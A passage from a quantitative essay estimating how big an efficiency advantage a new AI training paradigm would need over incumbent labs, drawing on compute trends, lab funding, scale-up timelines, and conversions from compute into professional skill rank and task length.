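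The Epoch index uses the Rosetta Stone method, in which capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a doubled slope on the index means a doubled g if k hasn't changed. But when the Rosetta Stone paper tested its method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. METR may have used a more careful test, and its interval excludes the possibility of no change, but a break in such an index needs support from other evidence.

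METR says it had such evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check that conclusion.

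When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace, but argues that unreleased internal models rule this out.

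Cotra notes that if the pace doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration, which means improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In the worked model, compute and methods each contributed 0.6 OOMs a year. Doubling the total to 2.4 leaves 1.8 for methods, or 63-fold a year, far above the rumoured 10×. The rumour may be out of date or refer to another company. Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been slower than 1.2, or its newer training may raise benchmark scores more than one would expect from a compute figure. Until somebody publishes the underlying numbers, I would treat 2.4 as near the top of the plausible range for g.

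There are also three explanations for the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, which now does much of the research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting that compute separately brings AI's share below half. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got large-scale reasoning training to work in late 2025, a year or more after OpenAI did. If so, the speed-up is largely a gain that OpenAI had already made, and there is less reason to expect another doubling.

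Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project already rely on evidence of this kind in their forecasts. Their main reason for expecting automated AI research in 2027 is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's work.

### What a challenger can share

A challenger that benefits from the same improvements as the incumbents loses less ground to them while it scales up, but the jump in capability is just as large.

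More and better chips help anyone who can pay for them. Public data and general engineering tools also carry over to a new method. Expert-written data helps only a team that owns it, and might help little if the new method learns in a very different way. Hardware optimisation is largely specific to one set-up, so a new method would need its own. Changes to the transformer, such as better attention or more expert subnetworks, don't help a method that uses neither attention nor expert subnetworks.

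Cotra estimates that AI research assistants would have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. Research needs compute as well as labour, so in a simple model where the two matter equally, a two- to threefold gain in methods requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold, and by more as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from their internal models. A team inside Anthropic would get the same help, but an outsider could use only the models on sale.

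The value of sharing grows quickly with delay. Take a yearly gain of 16-fold, made up of 4 from chips and 4 from methods, and suppose that half the gain in methods, a factor of 2, carries over. A one-year jump then takes these edges:

- With a one-year scale-up, 256 if the challenger shares nothing, 128 if it shares only the methods that carry over, and 32 if its compute grows too.
- With a three-year scale-up, about 65,000, 8,000 and 130.

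A slow challenger that benefits from most of the field's progress can need a smaller efficiency edge than a fast one that benefits from none of it.

### From pace to required edge

The better estimates of the industry's total improvement up to late 2025 fall between 12- and 40-fold a year. Anthropic's current pace is probably higher. Multiplying the earlier 1.2 OOMs by METR's low estimate of 1.3 would give 1.6 OOMs, or about 40-fold a year. Its central estimate of 2 would give 2.4 OOMs, or 250-fold, and its high estimate of 3 would give 3.6 OOMs, or 4,000-fold. The table stops at 2.4 OOMs because, with compute growing fourfold a year, the high estimate would require better methods to contribute 1,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe.

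The table assumes that incumbents' training compute grows fourfold a year and that the challenger takes a year to scale up. The challenger starts with as much compute as the incumbents use today and shares none of their gains in methods. Each jump is measured in years of progress at the pace given in its row.

| Incumbents' total gain per year | Gain from methods alone | Edge for a one-year jump if the challenger's compute stays flat | Edge if its compute also grows fourfold |
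|---|---|---|---|
| 8× (0.9 OOMs) | 2×, from the nanochat comparison | 64× | 16× |
| 12× (1.1 OOMs) | 3×, Ho and colleagues for 2012–2023 | 140× | 36× |
| 16× (1.2 OOMs) | 4×, Amodei's guess | 250× | 63× |
| 24× (1.4 OOMs) | 6×, Rosetta Stone | 580× | 140× |
| 40× (1.6 OOMs) | 10×, the rumour Davidson reports | 1,600× | 400× |
| 250× (2.4 OOMs) | 63×, if the 16-fold pace has doubled | 63,000× | 16,000× |

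## Evidence on how quickly a new method can be scaled up

The efficiency edge a new method needs depends on the incumbents' pace, the scale-up period (T), and the challenger's compute as a share of what incumbents use for a top system today (s).

### From the first transformer to GPT-3

The transformer is the best-documented case. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper about machine translation. They trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips. OpenAI then used the design for three general language models.

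| System | Made public | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, larger version | June 2017 | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 2 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The GPT-2 figure is an outside estimate because OpenAI published no total. T was just under three years from the first paper to GPT-3. Training compute grew about 14,000-fold in that time, and more than half of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, came in the last 15 months. The eight chips used in 2017 would have needed about 130 years to train GPT-3.

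Much of the time between the 2017 transformer paper and GPT-3 went into learning that scaling up was worthwhile. The 2017 paper showed that transformers translated better than existing systems with a fraction of the training compute, but that wasn't an obvious reason to train one with 10,000 times as much. GPT-1 showed that a model trained on general text could be adapted to many tasks, and GPT-2 could attempt some tasks with no adaptation at all. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI published scaling laws that quantified the benefit of scale.

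Engineering and funding also took time. GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the V100 chips that trained it held at most 32 gigabytes each, so engineers had to split the model across many chips. Nvidia published a method for this, Megatron-LM, in September 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and in May 2020 it announced a computer with 10,000 graphics processors that it had built for OpenAI.

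Chips were probably not the bottleneck. Nvidia had announced its V100 chip a month before the transformer paper appeared, and by OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind used roughly half as much compute on AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 Go-playing system, as GPT-3 required. A lab that was sure of the result could have trained something close to GPT-3 well before 2020. Google had the transformer first, but the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the company as "all-in" on reinforcement learning in the years before, and OpenAI worked out how to scale the new design.

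A challenger today could skip much of this, because investors and engineers already believe that scaling works. But GPT-3 only predicted text. ChatGPT came two and a half years later, after OpenAI had learned to tune such models to follow instructions. A method that learns differently might need a similar discovery.

### The steps today

If a team's method beats a transformer in a small experiment, the team then has to test it at several larger sizes to see whether the edge survives. With 1,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, a training run of 10²³ operations takes four days. With 64 it takes two months, and in spring 2026 even 64 were hard to find. *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out completely. Davidson guesses that leading labs measure algorithmic progress every few months, which would also give them practice at such comparisons.

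The team also needs code that uses the chips well. This took a long time even for attention, the central operation of the transformer. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah et al., 2024), published almost two years after the first H100s shipped, reports that its code reached up to 75% of the chip's rated speed, while the previous version of the standard code reached only 35%. Developers trained models on H100s before this faster code was available. A version good enough to start with probably takes a few months, or less with today's coding agents, and the work can overlap with the experiments.

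An outside team then has to rent or build a cluster. SemiAnalysis reported that in spring 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, so a newcomer faced a wait of about five months. The wait may have shortened since then, as by late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

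Building data centers takes longer, and the time varies widely. xAI said it installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it put them in an existing factory. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the first racks of chips arrived about a year after construction began in June 2024.

The training run itself is fairly short. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains that fast progress favours short runs because a lab can't use what it discovers during a run in that same run.

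The best length for a run depends on g, the number of OOMs a lab gains each year from better methods and more chips. If a system is due on a fixed date, a run of t years adds log₁₀(t) OOMs, but the lab loses gt OOMs by starting earlier, with older methods and fewer chips. The net gain is largest at t = 0.43/g. The best run lasts 4.3 months if g is 1.2 OOMs a year, and 2.2 months if g is 2.4. A challenger whose young method is improving faster than the incumbents' should choose an even shorter run.

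Post-training and testing come last. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Labs now release models far more often, so this step has clearly become shorter for familiar kinds of model. A new kind might still take seven months.

| Step | Team inside a leading lab | Well-funded outside lab |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the edge at several scales | 1–3 months | 3–9 months |
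| Writing efficient code (mostly in parallel) | 1–3 months | 2–6 months |
| Getting a cluster | days or weeks | 3–9 months to rent, about a year to build |
| Training run | 2–4 months | 2–4 months |
| Post-training and testing | 1–3 months | 2–6 months |

These ranges are judgements based on the few dates above. Allowing for some overlap between steps, they add up to roughly five to ten months inside a leading lab and one to two years outside one.

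Some methods also need data that doesn't yet exist and has to be collected. World models, which learn to predict how a scene will change and what an action will do to it, need video of ordinary activities filmed from a person's point of view. The site Transformer reports that start-ups pay people to cook or do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the site that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". If the comparison holds, the next step is large. OpenAI needed 15 months and about 160 times as much compute to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and it could take its text from the web.

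### What outside labs can buy

Several companies outside the dominant paradigm have each raised more than $300 million. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to build a system that learns only from its own experience, without human data. It raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised it. According to Transformer, World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, raised $1 billion for world models; AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched after leaving Meta, raised slightly more; and Odyssey raised $310 million.

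How much computing power this buys depends on rental prices, which are volatile. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53, well above what customers in its transaction index paid. Prices then seem to have started falling. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rental prices for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by more than a quarter in November.

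At $2.74, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $254 million, not the $185 million that the worked model assumed. A lab can't spend its whole fund on one run, though. It has to pay staff and run experiments, and most large providers prefer contracts of at least a year. Suppose Ineffable spends 40% of its money on a one-year contract and uses the cluster for its largest run for three months:

1. 40% of $1.1 billion is $440 million.
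2. A chip costs $2.74 × 8,760 hours, or about $24,000 a year, so the money rents 18,300 H100s.
3. In three months (2,190 hours), they supply 40 million chip-hours.
4. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 30% utilisation, each chip-hour is 1.08 × 10¹⁸ operations. The run totals 4.3 × 10²⁵.

So the largest run gets a tenth of the funds. The table applies the same rule to the others and to Unreasonable Labs, a much smaller company that combines language models with older, rule-based AI.

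| Lab | Funds raised | Largest run | Share of a 10²⁶ run | Share of a 5 × 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 43% | 9% |
| World Labs, AMI Labs | about $1 billion each | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 39% | 8% |
| Odyssey | $310 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 12% | 2% |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | 5 × 10²³ | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The table has two columns for the frontier because outsiders don't know how large the largest runs are. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many of its 2026 models took "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov guesses in a reply that some of the company's Opus models took less than that and that Opus 5.5 probably took more. The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ allows for models like Opus 5.5.

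Even the lower shares for the billion-dollar labs are far above the 1% that the worked model used for a poorly equipped challenger, partly because frontier runs were smaller than most people thought. backslashN considers the small size of these runs bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous systems.

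The shares could be wrong in either direction. Ineffable will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips instead of H100s, which should give it more compute per dollar. Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026) announces the cluster but doesn't disclose its size or price. A promising result would also bring in more money. On the other hand, reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If Ineffable reached 10% utilisation instead of 30%, its run would shrink to 1.4 × 10²⁵.

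The company's history also suggests roughly how long the preparations take. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) cites company records showing that the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set it up in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. It raised its money in April and announced the Google deal in June. In September, Kahn reported that it had hired the people who would run its computing infrastructure, its science team and its reinforcement learning. Assembling the lab therefore took ten months, even with a famous founder and at a time when money was unusually easy to raise. Transformer expects no product for quite some time.

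### Methods that run badly on existing chips

All these sums count operations, but a lab pays for chip time. If a new method needs fewer operations and the chips perform them more slowly, part of the edge disappears:

edge in chip time = edge in operations × (new method's utilisation ÷ old method's utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Transformers suit the chip well because, in training, it fetches a parameter once and uses it for thousands of tokens. A method that learns from one example at a time and changes its parameters after each, roughly as an animal does, might perform only one operation for every byte fetched. The chip would then run at about 0.33% of its rated speed, while transformers trained at 30% utilisation would perform operations about 90 times as fast. If the new method needed 100 times fewer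 operations, it would therefore be only about 1.1 times as fast and as cheap to train.

Sparse networks, in which most connections are zero, have a similar problem. If 99% of the connections are zero, the network in principle needs only 1% of the multiplications. But graphics processors multiply numbers in dense blocks, so they multiply most of the zeros anyway unless the zeros fall in a convenient pattern.

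Engineers can often recover part of the loss. They could run thousands of copies of the one-at-a-time learner side by side and pool what the copies learn, or keep a small model entirely in the chip's fast internal memory. Neither is certain to work, and pooling may destroy whatever made the method efficient. Otherwise, they need a new chip, which usually takes at least two years to design and manufacture. A challenger who needs one has to add that time to T.

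A new method's efficiency edge can also be larger when the method suits the available hardware. An LSTM has to read a text in order, which leaves much of a graphics processor idle, whereas a transformer processes every position at once during training. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as a main reason for the design. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was measured only in operations, so its advantage in chip time was probably larger.

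Ineffable's announcement says that learning from experience places "fundamentally different demands" on infrastructure, because the system has to generate experience, evaluate it and learn from it in real time. This comes from a press release for a cloud provider, but the point is sound, since a chip does no training while it waits for a simulator to finish.

Some advocates of brain-like methods expect that such a method could run on a single gaming GPU. If they are right, developers would not need time to get a cluster, and s would hardly matter.

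### When an incumbent scales the method itself

The established AI companies are looking for alternatives too. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced a world-model project at the start of 2025, that Meta later hired the project's leader, and that OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. So a new method could easily come from a team that already has a computing cluster.

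Reasoning training is a recent example of what such a team can do. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that OpenAI's o3 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as GPT-4 had for pretraining. On that basis, labs could scale the method up about 30-fold on chips they already had. Redwood understood the limit on scaling to be the supply of useful practice tasks, which labs were expanding rapidly. A method that needs a new kind of data could delay incumbents in the same way, however many chips they own.

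Money is much less of a constraint for incumbents. Ineffable's entire funding round would cover about ten days of Anthropic's computing bill. SemiAnalysis describes AI labs renting the equivalent of 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in a single deal. Each GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at 30% utilisation the smaller of these clusters could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. An incumbent's s can therefore exceed 1 if its managers are convinced. They may not be at the first attempt, so a tenth of a frontier run is a more cautious assumption.

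### Plausible ranges for T and s

The last column shows the edge, measured in chip time, that a challenger would need just to match the incumbents, before any jump. It assumes that the incumbents gain 1.2 OOMs a year and that the challenger shares none of those gains.

| Who scales the method up | T | s | Edge needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, on its own machines | 5–10 months | 0.1–1 | 3× to 100× |
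| Outside lab with about $1 billion | 1–2 years | 0.1–0.4 | 40× to 2,500× |
| Small group that attracts little money | 2–4 years | 0.001–0.005 | 50,000× to 60 million× |

The last row is the least certain, because a small group with convincing results could probably raise money quickly. Investors gave Ineffable $1.1 billion before it had a product. A group that can show a large edge at several scales would probably belong in the second row within a year, unless an incumbent bought it or copied the method first.

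## How much capability a given edge buys

A lead of 2 OOMs measures compute, which users don't care about. Two published conversions roughly translate effective compute into more familiar quantities: professional skill and the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### Compute and professional skill

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that with each tenfold increase in effective compute, a developer can run three times as many copies of the AI, and that each copy also works 1.25 times as fast and is about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled on the scale of human professionals.

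A standard deviation (SD) measures how much skill varies among people in a profession. If skill in a profession of two million people follows a bell curve, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone at 3 SD ranks 2,700th, and someone at 4 SD ranks 63rd. An AI at 5 SD would be slightly better than the best person in the field. A year of progress at 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) comes to about 1.4 SD.

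The skill figure matters most for a challenger, because a method that saves training compute may not take less compute to run, and so may not let the challenger run more copies or run them faster. Greenblatt guesses that a lab that put all its gains into skill would get only slightly more, perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SD per OOM. His figures are for AIs that can already automate AI research, and he expects lower returns before that point.

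Greenblatt draws on four comparisons:

| Comparison | SD per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | 2–4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–6 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations (SD) on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on AP calculus, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. In the contests, each reasoning model did about 1 SD better than the one before. o3 used ten times as much compute as o1 for the reasoning stage, and Greenblatt assumes a similar increase for the previous step.

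AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. That is roughly 1.9 SD for a little under three times the compute, which would be more than 4 SD per OOM. Greenblatt trusts this less than the other AI results because comparing two points in a single run can make progress look too fast. A later version with a larger model seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. AlphaGo Zero also searched through possible moves as it played, and he thinks the figure might be closer to 1 SD per OOM without that search.

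In humans, a brain 12% larger by volume (1 SD) goes with an IQ about 0.3 SD higher. Twenty such increases multiply the volume by about ten, which suggests 6 SD of IQ per order of magnitude (OOM) of brain volume. If half of each OOM of training compute goes into data instead of a larger model, the estimate falls to 3 SD per OOM of compute. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, partly because ageing shrinks brains and also lowers IQ for other reasons.

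His estimate of 1.2 is therefore the result from language models, raised slightly because the evidence from Go and brains suggests higher values. He describes it as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

### Above the human range

Greenblatt also has a simpler rule that each order of magnitude improves an AI's rank 20-fold. An AI as good as the 1,000th-best software engineer would become as good as the 50th-best. He applies the rule from about the top quarter of a profession upwards.

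The two models differ in how quickly people who can beat the AI become rare. Under the rank rule, their share of the population shrinks by a factor of 20 with every OOM, while under the bell curve the factor grows as the AI improves. A gain of 1.2 SD shrinks that share eightfold for an AI in the top quarter, but about a thousandfold for one that already matches the best person in the field.

Ranking better than first place means matching the best person across several imaginary Earths. An AI at 6 SD would match the best professional across 500 Earths, and one at 7 SD the best across 400,000. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program anyone could train with 10²⁵ operations would easily beat the best player across a billion Earths, although it might be only 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs overtook people. At 3 OOMs past that point, the rank rule gives 8,000 Earths, while the bell curve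 gives over 100 billion.

He prefers the bell curve overall, but expects the rank rule to be more accurate around the level of top humans, because AI has historically crossed that range more slowly than the bell curve implies. Neither is literally true far above that range, because human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 SD, after which there is no one to compare the AI with.

### Compute and task length

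Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled METR's task lengths, which are for a 50% success rate. They made two main assumptions:

1. Task length Y depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(A·C). C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better methods.
2. Methods improve according to dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ. E is the compute for experiments, λ sets how much it helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Research labour doesn't appear, so AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute.

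Between 2019 and 2025, task length and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates. Under these assumptions, this requires F to be a power law, with Y proportional to (A·C)^γ. The team estimated γ at about 0.454 by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, since methods hardly change within a family. Each OOM of effective compute then multiplies task length by 2.8, and doubling task length takes 4.6 times as much effective compute.

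The second assumption matters for the team's forecasts, because if research compute grows half as fast, so does task length. Under OpenAI's spending projections, the model puts month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. A challenger's edge makes A larger, so it doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does depend on the first, which treats a new paradigm as more compute for the old one. A method that kept learning while it worked might do much better on long tasks than the first assumption implies.

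A single slope explains about 95% of the variation within the two families, once the team corrects for each model's split of compute between size and data. But there are only 30 data points, the team inferred many of the task lengths from other benchmarks, and the line seems to flatten at the top. If it does, a given edge adds less capability at the frontier.

A simple model gives reason to expect some kind of power law. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a task made of many steps, each with the same independent chance p of success. An AI then has a 50% chance of completing a task of log(0.5)/log(p) steps. That is 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step and 138 at 99.5%, so the length roughly doubles each time the error rate halves.

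In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate from the Chinchilla results that halving the error rate would take about 90 times as much training compute, compared with the 4.6 times that Whitfill and colleagues found for doubling task length. One likely reason for the gap is that AI agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so an error in predicting text may not make them fail the task.

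Yearly growth rates give another check on the exponent. Task length used to grow 3.3-fold a year while effective compute grew by 1.2 OOMs a year, which implies an exponent of 0.43, close to the measured one. *METR Time Horizons* reports a recent pace of tenfold a year. That implies an exponent of 0.83 if effective compute still grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, but about 0.42 if it now grows by 2.4. So the recent speed-up may mean that each OOM now increases task length by a larger factor, or only that labs are increasing effective compute faster.

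### Three edges in both units

Suppose the best public AI ranks 500,000th in a profession of two million, at the edge of the top quarter, and succeeds at half of the eight-hour tasks it attempts. The table shows where a challenger's system would be if it led by the full edge at release. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 167 hours in a working month and 2,000 in a working year.

| Edge at release | Rank, at 1.2 SD per OOM | Rank, at 20-fold per OOM | Task length, exponent 0.454 | Task length, exponent 0.83 |
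|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 61,000th | 25,000th | 23 hours | 54 hours |
| 100× | 2,100th | 1,250th | 65 hours | 2.2 months |
| 10,000× | best of about 20 such professions | 3rd | 3.1 months | 8.6 years |

An edge of 10 takes an AI from the level of a fairly good professional to that of a clearly good one, and lengthens the tasks it can do from one day to between three and seven days. Users would notice, but they have seen similar steps before, such as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An edge of 100 takes the AI to the level of an outstanding professional, although at least a thousand people would still be better. At 10,000, the conversions give different answers on whether any human expert is still better, and their estimates of task length differ by a factor of more than 30.

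With equal compute, a four-month training run reduces a 100-fold efficiency edge in the laboratory to 40-fold at release. Skill then rises by 1.9 standard deviations instead of 2.4, and at the lower exponent the new system completes 43-hour tasks instead of 65-hour ones.

### When a small edge has a large effect

Both scales are smooth, but an employer's use of AI can change abruptly at one point on them. If AI does 90% of a job almost instantly and a person does the rest, the job goes 10 times as fast. At 95%, it goes 20 times as fast. At 100%, the person's speed no longer limits the job, and the employer can run as many copies of the AI as it has chips for.

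One such threshold is the AI Futures Project's "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the forecasters behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated in August that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make it about 20 times as fast. He expected the speed-up minus one to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

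The edge needed to cover the same distance at once depends on how many OOMs labs gain in those months. It is about 130-fold if they gain 1.2 OOMs a year, and about 18,000-fold if they gain 2.4. But a company whose engineers already worked ten times as fast would be only about five months short of the threshold, so at 1.2 OOMs a year, a 3.5-fold edge at release would take it across. That edge is less than 0.7 SD on the skill scale, yet the company could then do without its engineers.

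Crossing a capability threshold could have a very large effect. Greenblatt guesses that when AI can fully automate AI research, one company will be able to run about 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which equals the labour of a million researchers. Some dangerous abilities have thresholds too. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of guiding a novice through the key steps of a dangerous biological or chemical process. Once a model can do this reliably, most of the harm may become possible, and further improvement may add little.

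Such thresholds are hard to find on the task-length scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour score doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

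A 50% success rate is also too low for an employer who needs dependable work. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the tasks an AI completes 99% of the time would be 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. Making eight-hour tasks 99% reliable would then require an edge of about 11,000 with the exponent of 0.454, or 160 with 0.83. Real failures are less evenly spread. On tasks close to its measured limit, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer could safely give it the first third today, but the tasks it always fails might require a different ability rather than fewer slips.

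### When a large edge has a small effect

A chess program on an ordinary smartphone can beat the world champion, so a 10,000-fold edge adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people, though it would be very valuable in a match against other programs. Fogelson and colleagues show that on any measure with a ceiling, a lead in compute eventually stops mattering, because those with less compute approach the same ceiling.

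The same system can be judged by both kinds of measure. In the paper's example, one engineer checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, while another wants to hand over the longest task possible. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so even a much better model soon makes little difference to the first engineer, but the second keeps benefiting. When only the best product wins the contract, even a tiny lead can be worth a lot.

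Greater skill seems to make research much more productive, but less so than the ranks might suggest. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that a top AI researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. Greenblatt puts the gap between a company's median employee and its best few researchers at roughly 3 SD. If value grows by the same factor with each SD, an edge of 100 makes each experiment about three times as valuable. That would help, but a lab without enough chips for its experiments would still be short of them. Returns to skill could also fall sharply far above the human range, and no human data would show this in advance.

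A challenger may also lack improvements that incumbents have built up over years, such as better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it only about 15-fold, so the gains partly overlapped.

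Anyone can download those text collections, but not the expert-written material and practice problems that leading labs have paid for. Suppose this private material is also worth a factor of 12. If a challenger measured a 100-fold edge by training both methods on public text, its lead over the incumbents' real products would be only about 8-fold, which is worth 1.1 SD instead of 2.4. The factor could be smaller for large models, since they may gain less from careful selection of text. It could also be larger, because the experiment left out everything that labs do after pretraining.

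The work done on a model after pretraining matters a lot, as o3's lead over GPT-4o showed. Without it, a new method could produce a model that predicts text much better than its rivals but is still a worse assistant.

### The edge needed to skip a range

These conversions also give the efficiency edge needed to go from a useful assistant to a system better than any expert, with no public system in between. Suppose again that the assistant is at the bottom of the top quarter of a profession of two million, and that the new system is just above the best person, 4.3 SD higher. For task length, suppose the assistant can handle tasks that take one working day. Nobody knows what length corresponds to "better than any expert", so the table includes both a month and a year.

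| Conversion | OOMs needed | Edge needed at release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 SD per OOM | 3.6 | 4,000× |
| 1 SD per OOM, as on exams | 4.3 | 21,000× |
| 2–4 SD per OOM, as in Go | 1.1–2.2 | 12× to 150× |
| 20-fold in rank per OOM | 4.4 | 24,000× |
| From a day to a month, exponent 0.454 | 2.9 | 800× |
| From a day to a year, exponent 0.454 | 5.3 | 190,000× |
| From a day to a year, exponent 0.83 | 2.9 | 750× |

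Davidson estimated a similar distance in earlier work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs to AI that can do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his answer ranges from 1 to 9 OOMs and is most concentrated around 4. A low value is possible because human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which might correspond to just ten times as much training compute.

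Most of the estimates based on language models, as well as Davidson's central figure, fall between a factor of about 1,000 and a factor of 200,000. The Go results are the main reason to consider a much smaller edge, but few professions are like Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, and where an AI can play millions of games against itself.

The delay before release raises these requirements because incumbents keep improving in the meantime. At 1.2 SD per OOM, a challenger with equal compute needs a laboratory edge of about 10,000x if it takes four months to scale up, and about 64,000x if it takes a year. If incumbents gain 2.4 OOMs a year, the one-year figure rises to about a million. The only edge of roughly this size in the evidence so far is the transformer's over the LSTM, and that estimate relies on a long extrapolation to 10²⁶ operations.

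The uncertainty is even wider than the table suggests, especially for task length. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) raises the question of whether fully automating coding requires an AI that can do month-long tasks or 100-year tasks. With the lower exponent, 100-year tasks would require an edge of about 5 billion. But the same article argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has no finite limit on task length, so task length must eventually grow faster than any power law. The edge could then be much smaller. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the assumption about how quickly this growth speeds up can move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

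Superintelligence is much further away on the skill scale. The AI Futures Project defines it as an AI that, in virtually all cognitive work, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. If the best human is 5 SD above the median professional, superintelligence is another 10 SD up, or 8.3 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate. A single constant efficiency edge of 200 million times is very hard to believe, so a new paradigm would probably have to reach superintelligence through further research, including research by its own AIs.

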